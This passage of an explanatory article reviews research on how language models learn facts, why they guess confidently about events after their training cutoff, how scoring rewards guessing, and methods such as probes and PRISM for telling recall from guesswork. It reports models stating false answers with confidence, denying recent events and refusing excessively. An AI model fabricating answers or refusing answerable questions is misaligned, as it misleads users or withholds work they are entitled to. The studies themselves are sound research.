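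The attention-patching experiment tested this idea. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. To recall a birthplace, the model has to draw on the person's name when it predicts the city. Early in training, it draws mainly on words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "is a native of". Training corrects a wrong prediction by adjusting parameters along the same connections, so little of the correction reaches the parameters that process the name.

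Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different steps. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but had it use the attention weights of a saved copy instead of its own, while the rest of the model learned as usual. The new model learned faster with attention weights from later in the plateau, and showed no plateau when the weights came from after it.

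Attention copied from steps 500 and 1,000, on the other hand, was worse than the attention of an untrained model. The researchers suggest that the model at this stage attends to the type of attribute, which is enough to predict the overall distribution of values, and neglects the name. Learning the category first therefore seems to hinder learning the facts for a while. Direct measurements showed that attention to the name was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, but the patching experiment is an intervention, so it gives better evidence that attention delays the learning.

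Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) had already derived a similar order mathematically in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They studied a much simpler model, with a single attention head, that reads a subject and a relation mixed with random filler tokens and has to produce the answer. Each relation has its own set of answers, so the relation alone reveals the category. They proved that training passes through what they call a "hallucination" stage, in which the model outputs the distribution of answers for the relation, regardless of the subject.

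### Overconfidence on unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, the model barely used the names, so its loss was no different for these people. Shortly afterwards, as the loss for people in the training data fell below the baseline, the loss for the unseen people rose above it. A loss above the baseline means the model had stopped spreading its probability in line with how often each value occurred and was giving high probabilities to particular wrong values.

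The model was still less confident about people it had not seen in training than about those it had. Its most likely token had a lower probability on average, and its predictions had higher entropy. Confidence therefore gives some information about whether the model is recalling or guessing, but Zucchet and colleagues did not build a detector from it or report how often one would be wrong.

The model may be overconfident for two reasons. First, training only penalises wrong predictions about people in the training data, so nothing directly teaches the model to fall back on the overall frequencies for a new name. Second, new names are made of familiar parts. About 70 of the 64,000 people share each of the 900 possible first names. Once the model uses names to find answers, a new combination can activate some of what it stored about other people. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people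 influence the answer about a new person.

A trained model's guess can therefore be worse than a calibrated draw from the category, one whose probabilities match the real frequencies. In the four-team example, suppose the model gives one team a probability of 0.9 for each unseen final, but which team it favours depends on the tournament's name and is unrelated to the result. If it favours each team as often as that team wins, it will be right about 34 per cent of the time, and its average loss will be about 3.27 bits, against 1.75 for the baseline.

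A random draw from calibrated probabilities would also be right 34 per cent of the time, but without overconfidence. Always answering "Spain", the favourite, would be right 50 per cent of the time. In this example, letting the name of an unseen tournament influence the answer makes the model more confident and less accurate than if it always named the favourite. The invented biographies could show only the increase in confidence, because their values are equally likely and every guess has the same chance of being right.

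The overconfidence also made it harder to add new people later. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training the finished model on new biographies alone, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training worked much better on people who were rare in the original data, even though rare and unseen facts can look alike in a test of accuracy. Accuracy on 120,000 of these rarely mentioned people rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70, without the same collapse.

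### From invented people to real text

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication. The researchers trained Pythia-160M (about 160 million parameters) on biographies of 100,000 invented people with five attributes each. The model also went through a long plateau, whether the training data contained one biography per person or several. A copy saved during the plateau gave more similar answers to any one sentence template than a copy from the end of training, so during the plateau the model was relying on the template and largely ignoring the person.

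Wang and colleagues explain this by analyzing a one-layer model. The words of a template occur in many people's biographies, while a name occurs in only one person's, so the model learns the template's associations sooner. This agrees with the counts of cities and people above, but the analysis makes strong simplifications, including the single layer and different learning rates for different parts of the model.

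Their experiments also show that a model trained many times on a fact in the same words may memorise the sentence without being able to recall the fact in other wordings. When Pythia-160M was trained on five differently worded biographies per person, it predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 94.65 per cent of the time in new wordings. When it was trained repeatedly on a single biography per person, its accuracy was 95.82 per cent in the wording it had trained on but only 15.42 per cent in new ones.

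Real training data contains much more than biographies. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and found that small models could fail to learn the facts at all. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model still had near-zero accuracy after encountering each person about 3,000 times. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to 80 per cent when the share of biographies increased from 30 to 40 per cent.

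Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall loss more by learning general patterns in web text than by storing facts about people who rarely appear in it. But capacity is unlikely to explain the plateau in the original experiment. The attributes of 64,000 people amount to about 3.8 million bits, and that model could store about 88 million, based on an earlier estimate of two bits per parameter that Gu and colleagues cite.

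In their theory, a model that is too small stays at the same loss as one that knows nothing about the people, so for rare facts the plateau may never end. The minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact falls as the model grows. In their experiments it fell roughly in proportion to size^−1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend for real facts in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency.

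### Checkpoints of larger models

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training, so researchers can look for the same order in models trained on real text. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 160 facts. The model took until step 25,000 to rank the correct answer first in 80 per cent of cases for facts whose answers are mostly places, and until step 70,000 for facts whose answers are people, such as authors and film directors. Around step 70,000, the correct name was already among the ten most likely answers much more often than it was ranked first.

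Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model identifies a pool of relevant candidates fairly early and then has to learn to rank them correctly. This fits the idea that the model learns the category first, but does not establish it. They scored only the first token of each answer and did not check whether the wrong candidates were also names of people. A correct name among the top ten may already reflect partial knowledge of the fact. Their first checkpoint also comes after 20 billion tokens, which is probably too late to catch a short initial phase like the one seen with the biographies.

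Models also don't learn all real facts at the same time. *LMEnt* checked a model every 20,000 steps and found that it learned and forgot facts throughout training, with the largest share of newly learned facts in the last interval. It learned some facts that had occurred fewer than about ten times in an interval and forgot others that had occurred more than a thousand times. Frequency still matters a great deal on average. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that it strongly predicted recall across OLMo checkpoints, from early in training onwards. A real model is therefore likely to be at different stages for different facts, able to recall the 2022 winner of a famous tournament but only to guess the winner of an obscure one.

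Models may also go through a stage of recognition between guessing and recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the answer. Davidson and colleagues point out that the choice of wrong answers matters in such a test, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A model that knows only that the answer must be a city can rule out "Banana" but not "London".

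GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when tested on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recognise nor produce facts that had little text written about them. They could recognise facts with more coverage, and could also produce those with more still. This is the best evidence here from recent large models, but it compares different facts in finished models instead of following one fact through training. It also concerns whether models recognise the fact itself, not whether they know its category.

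The no-knowledge baseline is also less clear in real data. As *From Data to Knowledge* notes, text that does not state a fact may still contain enough information for an educated guess, and names offer clues too. A model can therefore predict better than the overall frequencies would allow without recalling the fact. In the invented biographies, a loss below the baseline is evidence of recall because such clues were removed.

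The overconfidence result is the hardest to extend to news events. Zucchet and colleagues describe their test of unseen people as a preliminary exploration. Their model was trained on text about the same people repeatedly, whereas a model trained on web text keeps encountering new names and incurs a higher loss each time it is overconfident about one. That could make it more cautious. The researchers tried adding people gradually during training and saw no significant change in the overconfidence, but they used a small model and artificial data.

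The problem may be worse for news events. "2026 Harbour Cup" and "2022 Harbour Cup" differ only in the year, so they are much more alike than the names of two strangers who share a first name, and a model could easily give the 2022 winner for 2026 with high confidence. Ye and colleagues put their questions about events after the cutoff only to finished models, so the results cannot show when in training such confidence arises.

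## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

A model that has no record of the 2026 Harbour Cup final can guess Spain or say that it doesn't know. Its developer can change which response it gives without teaching it anything about football. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put the same 784 questions to three small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each answered between 30 and 32 per cent correctly. But on questions about events after the training cutoff, Llama abstained in 97.5 per cent of the cases where it did not give the right answer, while Qwen did so in 37 per cent.

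### Why pretraining produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues offer one explanation for each stage of training. They call any plausible false statement a hallucination, so the term covers wrong guesses about unseen facts as well as other errors. Their argument about pretraining has five premises:

1. The training text contains no errors. This favours the model, because real text does contain errors and a model can repeat them.
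2. Pretraining fits the model to the distribution of the text, which leaves it roughly calibrated.
3. Producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.
4. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can pick out the true statement only if it has read it.
5. The training text leaves out many of these facts, and the share that it states exactly once indicates how many.

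"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate will be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

To connect producing statements with recognising them, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier. They mix true statements with an equal share of random false ones, and the classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Let err be the probability that the model produces a false statement and err_c the classifier's error rate. Then:

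err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of false ones. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is only 1/364, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A classifier that could do no better than chance would err half the time. The right-hand side would then be close to 1, so nearly everything the model stated would be false.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training text gives them. If δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the difference. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI measurements that fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that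 rewards preferred outputs.

Facts that appear only once in a training text indicate how many facts the text has left out. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, if the text continued, the next birthday would have about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to someone whose birthday had not yet appeared. The model may well have stored the 200 birthdays it read once, but it has to guess the ones the text left out.

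The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this rate. With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, the following holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

For a perfectly calibrated model answering questions about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent with a million training examples and 18 per cent with a hundred million. With ten thousand, it guarantees no minimum. The rule that a 20 per cent singleton rate means a 20 per cent error rate therefore needs a very large training set. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

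Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Another form avoids this but requires an extra assumption about how the probabilities are distributed.

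The newer theorem gets stronger as the text grows, but it relies on its own demanding assumption that every possible answer is equally likely. This is nearly true of birthdays, but some football teams win more often than others. A model that always names the most frequent winner will be right about some finals it has never read about, so its error rate can be lower than the theorem implies.

The theorem also assumes that people ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as appear in the training text. A question about the 2026 final breaks this assumption because the text doesn't cover that period. Kalai and colleagues mention such mismatches as a further source of errors. The text leaves out all facts about events after the cutoff, so there is no need to estimate how many are missing.

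Kalai and colleagues maintain that false answers are avoidable despite this argument. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Pretraining would not produce such a program because its output would poorly match the distribution of ordinary text, but post-training can move a model in that direction.

### What tests reward

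Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from building models that say they do not know. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess scores higher on average than an abstention whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale, but an abstention may still score lower than a fair reply that contains false statements.

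A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

This is greater than zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows its value for the two Harbour Cup finals and for a blind guess at a birthday. For the finals, it uses 0.96 as the chance of correctly recalling the 2022 winner and 0.30 as the chance that Spain won in 2026. Abstaining scores zero in every column.

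| Answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 winner, p = 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 2026 winner, p = 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| Birthday, p = 0.003 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is overconfident about unseen subjects, like the ones trained on invented biographies, might give Spain a probability of 0.95 and answer even when an error loses nine points.

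Kalai and colleagues want popular tests to penalise errors, because the few specialised tests that already do so can't outweigh the many popular ones that reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty is secret, a harsh one favours models that rarely guess and a mild one favours models that guess often, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can adapt to any value. They concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since a reply can also hedge or leave out a doubtful detail.

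A more serious weakness is that the argument shows which behaviour would maximise a score, but not that developers train models to maximise those scores. Kalai and colleagues also report no experiment in which changing the grading changed a model's behaviour.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models abstained on more than 35,000 questions that they should have declined to answer outright. The questions come from 20 datasets, and some have false premises, lack necessary details or concern events after the cutoff. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

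Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of the Tülu 3 model saved after each stage of post-training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. We would expect this if rewarding correct answers encourages guessing. But this kind of training changes much else about a model, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward caused the drop.

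The questions about recent events came from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. A question counted as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the model's cutoff. Models that answered more of the other questions correctly tended to abstain less often on the unanswerable ones. These errors can differ from the one about the Harbour Cup, because a model that names last year's prime minister is recalling a fact that used to be true, whereas no earlier text gave a winner for the 2026 final. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current ones. A small language model classified which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

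### Familiar names

Incentives may explain why a developer ends up with a model that guesses, but not why the same model answers one question and declines the next. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside the Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features indicated whether the model recognised the athlete or film in a question. By adjusting these features, the researchers could make the chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, so post-training had apparently repurposed an existing recognition mechanism.

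In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. According to Kazei's summary, the model refuses to answer by default, but features for familiar entities suppress this refusal. The model gives a false answer when these features suppress the refusal even though it lacks the fact.

A new event involving a familiar subject could cause this failure. The Harbour Cup appears in many training documents, so its name should activate the features that suppress a refusal. The model would then name a likely national team, although its training data does not include the result of a final played after the cutoff. This is an inference from the two studies. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model recognised the entity, whereas a direct test would ask for both old and new facts about the same familiar subject.

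In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) criticise earlier work on this point because a model can make up one detail about a person while recalling others correctly. They collected facts about 3,669 footballers, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of these, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact correctly and missed at least one other. They then trained probes on the model's activations to predict, before it answered, whether it would recall each fact correctly. The probes were right 82 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for a random baseline.

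The probes may detect only whether a model has a rough idea of the answer, which it can get just from knowing what kind of answer fits. Tamoyan and colleagues count a token of the correct answer as known if it is among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if it is in the least likely 30 per cent of the vocabulary. By that standard, the model in the opening example counts as knowing that Norway won, because it gives Norway a probability of 3 per cent. The probes may therefore not provide the signal that a model would need to decline the 2026 question and still answer the one about 2022.

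Models don't always answer questions about familiar subjects. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, including results for the 2034 football World Cup. It tests methods that look up the relevant facts and add them to the question. Even with those facts supplied, Llama-3.1-8B abstained 72.53 per cent of the time and averaged 17.09 per cent correct. Perhaps a date far in the future is enough to make a model refuse, even when the tournament is well known. The figures don't separate the effect of the date from other causes, such as how the facts were presented.

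### ConfabQA

Kazei's 784 questions, called ConfabQA, make it easier to separate the effect of a date from the effect of a missing fact. A simpler test might compare easy questions about the past with questions about events after the cutoff. The model would get most of the first group right and most of the second wrong, so a probe that seemed to detect missing knowledge might only be detecting recent dates. ConfabQA adds obscure questions from before the cutoff, whose answers were probably in the training data but which a small model often gets wrong. The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B gave these results:

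| Questions | Number | Correct | Wrong | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 (62.2%) | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 (33.3%) | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 (19.5%) | 246 | 147 |

Qwen gave 156 wrong answers to questions about the period before the cutoff and never refused to answer one. Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date, not uncertainty about the answer, trigger Qwen's refusals. Nearly every question about the later period names a year, but Qwen refused fewer than a third of these questions and answered half of them wrongly.

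Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how errors are scored. On the 488 later questions, Llama gave one correct answer and 12 wrong ones, and refused the rest. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for errors, Qwen scores 95 and Llama scores 1. Subtracting a point for each error changes the scores to −151 for Qwen and −11 for Llama, which makes Llama's policy better. Part of Qwen's lead in correct answers may reflect later training data.

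Many of the wrong answers belong to the right category. Asked who directed *Three Colors: Blue*, Qwen named Jean-Pierre Jeunet instead of Krzysztof Kieślowski, and it gave Konrad Adenauer as West German chancellor for the years when Willy Brandt was. Kazei dropped a fifth subject, sport, because the model got none of 26 questions right. For baseball's 2023 World Series, which the Texas Rangers won, it answered that the Los Angeles Dodgers had beaten the Chicago Cubs in seven games. This resembles a real result, but the two teams play in the same league and so can't meet in a World Series.

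Qwen also denied recent events. It claimed that Ridley Scott had directed no sequel to *Gladiator*, although *Gladiator II* came out in November 2024. Asked about the second Trump administration, it replied that there was no United States Attorney General as of February 2025. The first reply was graded as wrong and the second as a refusal, but both are false. When Google's Gemini regraded the replies using web search, it marked 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. Qwen may therefore have admitted ignorance in only about 110 replies.

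### Baselines that see only the question

Kazei then trained probes on Qwen's activations just before the first word of its reply. A probe can predict correctly from features of the question, such as a year, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. To check for this, Kazei trained other classifiers without the activations, using the question's words, its length and any year it mentioned. Some versions also used its subject area and expected difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

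| Prediction | Always the most common outcome | Best classifier without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 |

Qwen's activations help predict whether it will refuse better than the question alone does, but they add little or nothing to predictions of whether its answer will be correct. The probe predicts correctness 12.4 points better than always guessing the most common outcome, but about ten of those points are available from the question alone.

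The result was different for Llama. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe for correctness beat the best question-only classifier by 24.9 points for Llama, compared with 4.4 for Qwen. The margin was only 5.8 points for a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so size is probably not the reason. Kazei suggests the difference comes from the post-training of Llama 3, in which Meta generated refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. The published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma mention no such stage. This explanation is plausible, but the model families differ in other ways too.

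### Changing the first words

Kazei tested whether the signal for refusal has any effect by adding a vector to the activations before the first word. On 30 questions that Qwen had previously answered wrongly, pushing towards refusal made it begin 97 per cent of its replies with words typical of its refusals, mostly "As", but only 30 per cent of the full replies were refusals. In the others, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then answered. Forcing it to begin with those words, without changing the activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time.

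At the strongest setting, pushing the other way turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers. Almost none became correct, which suggests that the model did not have the facts it was asked for. When Kazei applied the same push to questions that Qwen had answered correctly, 93 per cent of the answers stayed correct. Even the strongest push towards refusal left 53 per cent correct, although every reply now opened like a refusal. The vector thus mainly controls how the reply begins, and what follows depends largely on whether the model has the fact. The vector still has some effect on what follows, since the strongest push towards refusal made a third of the correct answers wrong.

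Qwen answers by default and needs a trigger to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues found the reverse in their models. Kazei searched 32,768 features for one that marked false answers and found none. False answers seem to come from the same process as ordinary answers, but without the relevant fact.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the same decision in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the model produced its first word, they took its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched the model's behaviour 97.6 per cent of the time.

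The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did respond to whether a question had an answer. But it was still positive for an average of 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the difference to a small part of each model, typically about 5 per cent of the components they examined. Components in earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and later ones pushed towards abstention, often too weakly to reverse it. Making the earlier components ten times stronger nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but making the later ones even a thousand times stronger did little to stop the model from answering unanswerable questions.

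The questions in the three datasets were unanswerable because they had no definite answer or because a supporting passage was missing. None of the datasets was built around the training cutoff, so it is unclear how far this pattern holds for recent events.

Kazei's results have limits. The models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and Gemini agreed with its grades 87 per cent of the time. Before the experiments, nobody verified the reference answers to 400 of the 488 later questions. An automated check afterwards, which was also unverified, flagged 22 of these 400 as having wrong reference answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous.

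The division between earlier and later questions is also imprecise. According to their recorded dates, 107 of the later questions concern facts from before the stated cutoff of September 2024. In science, Qwen did better on the later questions (42.0 per cent) than on the earlier ones (28.7 per cent), apparently because its post-training had included recent facts about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX. Some of the 95 correct answers therefore probably came from recall.

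### Where the model places the present

A model could avoid many wrong guesses if it knew when its training data ended and declined questions about anything later. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in two ways. They first gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs, such as "was", with those of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implicit current year. In 13 base models, that year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues.

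The verb tense a model predicts after a year seems to follow from how often the two occurred together in its training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted these pairings in samples of OLMo 2's training text, and the counts closely matched the model's predictions. A model can therefore predict the right tense without having any record of where its data ends. The researchers also tried twice to recover the current year from what models had learned about events, but neither attempt gave a clear result.

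The other test asked for the current year. After pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave 2016 on average, with about 6 per cent confidence, although its data ran to 2023. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, it answered 2023 to every version of the question. That was also the year mentioned most often in the examples, so the model may have learned which year to name rather than when its training data ended.

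The year a model gives as current can also differ from the year its choice of tense implies. When the researchers stated a different year in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message, models gave that year as the current one in 94.6 per cent of cases, but their choice of tense matched it in only 1.7 per cent. Further training on text with shifted years changed the tense to match in one of eight models. Telling a model that it is August 2026 may therefore change the date it gives when asked without changing how it treats 2026 elsewhere. Researchers have not tested whether this mismatch makes a model more likely to guess the winner of a recent final.

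Misjudging the date can also lead a model to refuse too often. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 accounts by the programmer Simon Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as examples of models that refused excessively and had misidentified their cutoff.

Even a reliable sense of the year would not be precise enough for the Harbour Cup, because the model's data ends in April 2026 and the final took place that July. When van Adrichem and colleagues added months to their tense test, the estimates were off by about nine months on average, and by five years for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

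## Telling recall from guesswork and name-based inference

A model can answer correctly without recalling the answer. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because its training text gave the writer's birthplace, or because her name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* and point out that earlier researchers studying how models retrieve facts assumed the model had recalled every correct answer they collected.

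Much of that research used CounterFact, a set of unfinished factual sentences. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, completes 1,209 of them correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these answers could have come from a cue in the sentence. An Italian-sounding name is enough to complete "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", and "professionally plays the sport of ice" leads to "hockey" whatever name comes before it. About 365 answers concerned subjects that were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised. About 478 of the 1,209 had neither problem.

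### Three tests for an answer

PRISM, the method that Saynova and colleagues developed, collects clear examples of recall, guesswork and heuristic answers. It applies three tests to a model's completion of a sentence:

1. The completion must be the right kind of thing, such as a place after "was born in".
2. It must be among the model's three likeliest next tokens for at least five wordings of the sentence.
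3. It must not be an answer that the model could have taken from the subject's name or the sentence's wording alone.

The first test concerns only the category, as category precision does. The other two concern how the model chose the entity. Together they give four groups:

| Group | Right kind of thing | Stable | Free of surface cues | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | no | – | – | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → other |
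| Guesswork | yes | no | – | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → Ohio |
| Heuristic answer | yes | yes | no | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → Ukraine |
| Exact recall | yes | yes | yes | "Palermo is the capital of" → Sicily |

PRISM counts an answer as guesswork only if it comes up for a single wording, and it leaves out answers that come up for two, three or four.

Saynova and colleagues look for surface cues in three ways. They check whether the answer overlaps with the subject, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". To detect cues in people's names, they have the model complete a sentence such as "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" and don't accept "Sweden" as evidence of recall if it is among the ten most likely completions. They also replace the subject with a pronoun, as in "She was born in", and reject any answer among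 the ten most likely completions of that sentence.

The name check can reject answers that the model did recall. A model that had read about Lindgren might complete the sentence about common names with "Sweden" because of what it had read. This is acceptable for PRISM, which only needs clean examples and does not have to sort every answer. But it means the method can't measure how often models recall facts, or determine whether the answer about Lindgren came from recall or from the name.

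The researchers also used page views to separate recall from guesswork. An answer could count as exact recall only if it was correct and its subject had a popularity score of at least 1,000, based on visits to the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019. For guesswork, the score could be no higher than 1,000. They built separate collections for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B because each model has stored different facts. Across seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work, only 191 facts met the conditions for exact recall in GPT-2 XL, and 580 did in Llama 2 7B.

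### Invented subjects

For the heuristic answers, Saynova and colleagues used people, towns, bands and other subjects that do not exist. GPT-2 XL therefore can't have recalled a country for Serok Nuvrome. It gave "Ukraine" for six of the seven wordings, most likely because of how the name sounds. A name generator supplied 1,000 fantasy names for people, plus 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles. The researchers removed any name that exactly matched an entry in Wikidata.

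A model cannot recall a fact about an invented subject, but facts about other people can still influence its answer. GPT-2 XL linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy and the invented Roch Chagnon with anthropology, the field of the real Napoleon Chagnon. These were among the 1,771 stable answers about invented subjects that the checks for surface cues missed in GPT-2 XL.

Saynova and colleagues excluded these answers, but the number shows how much the checks can miss, so some answers in the recall group may also be heuristic. The name check works only for people, but a model could also infer from the name that the music genre Shibuya-kei comes from Japan, which is one of the published examples of exact recall.

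### What a stable answer shows

PRISM separates guesswork from other factual answers by rewording the prompt. A model that has stored a fact should be able to produce it under various wordings, but if it has no reason to prefer one city to another, a small change in wording may change its answer. Suppose a model picks its top three cities at random from 20 plausible ones, separately for each of five wordings. The chance that at least one city makes all five lists is about 20 × 0.15⁵, or 1 in 660.

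Real guesses are less random than this, because a model's preferences carry over from one wording to the next. GPT-2 XL named Canada as the country of citizenship of an invented person, Balo Windhair, in five wordings of the prompt, apparently because "Canada" is a likely ending for any sentence about citizenship. The model in the opening example might likewise name Spain however the user words the question, because Spain has won the Harbour Cup most often. PRISM would class this as a heuristic answer if the model still favoured Spain when a pronoun replaced the tournament's name. So a stable answer is evidence against a random choice, but not against a systematic bias.

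A model can also have stored a fact even when its answer changes with the wording. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single biography per person. That model would fail a test with new wordings on most of the facts it could reproduce in the original wording.

The requirement of five wordings is stricter for some relations than for others. PRISM has only five wordings for birthplace, so an answer must come up in all of them. It has 16 for country of origin, including close variants such as "was created in" and "that was created in", so five is less than a third of them. Saynova and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at examples and expect slightly different values to change little. None of their questions was about events after a cutoff, so they did not measure how stable answers to such questions are.

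### Causal tracing

If recall and guesswork are different processes, they should look different inside the model. A transformer processes text in layers (GPT-2 XL has 48). In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's information separately. The model predicts the next token from the activations at the last token of the sentence.

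Causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how much each of these steps contributes to an answer. For "Palermo is the capital of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally, saving its activations and the probability of "Sicily".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Palermo", which should make "Sicily" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer.
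4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns, then do the same for every other token and layer.

Saynova and colleagues express the result as a share of the lost probability:

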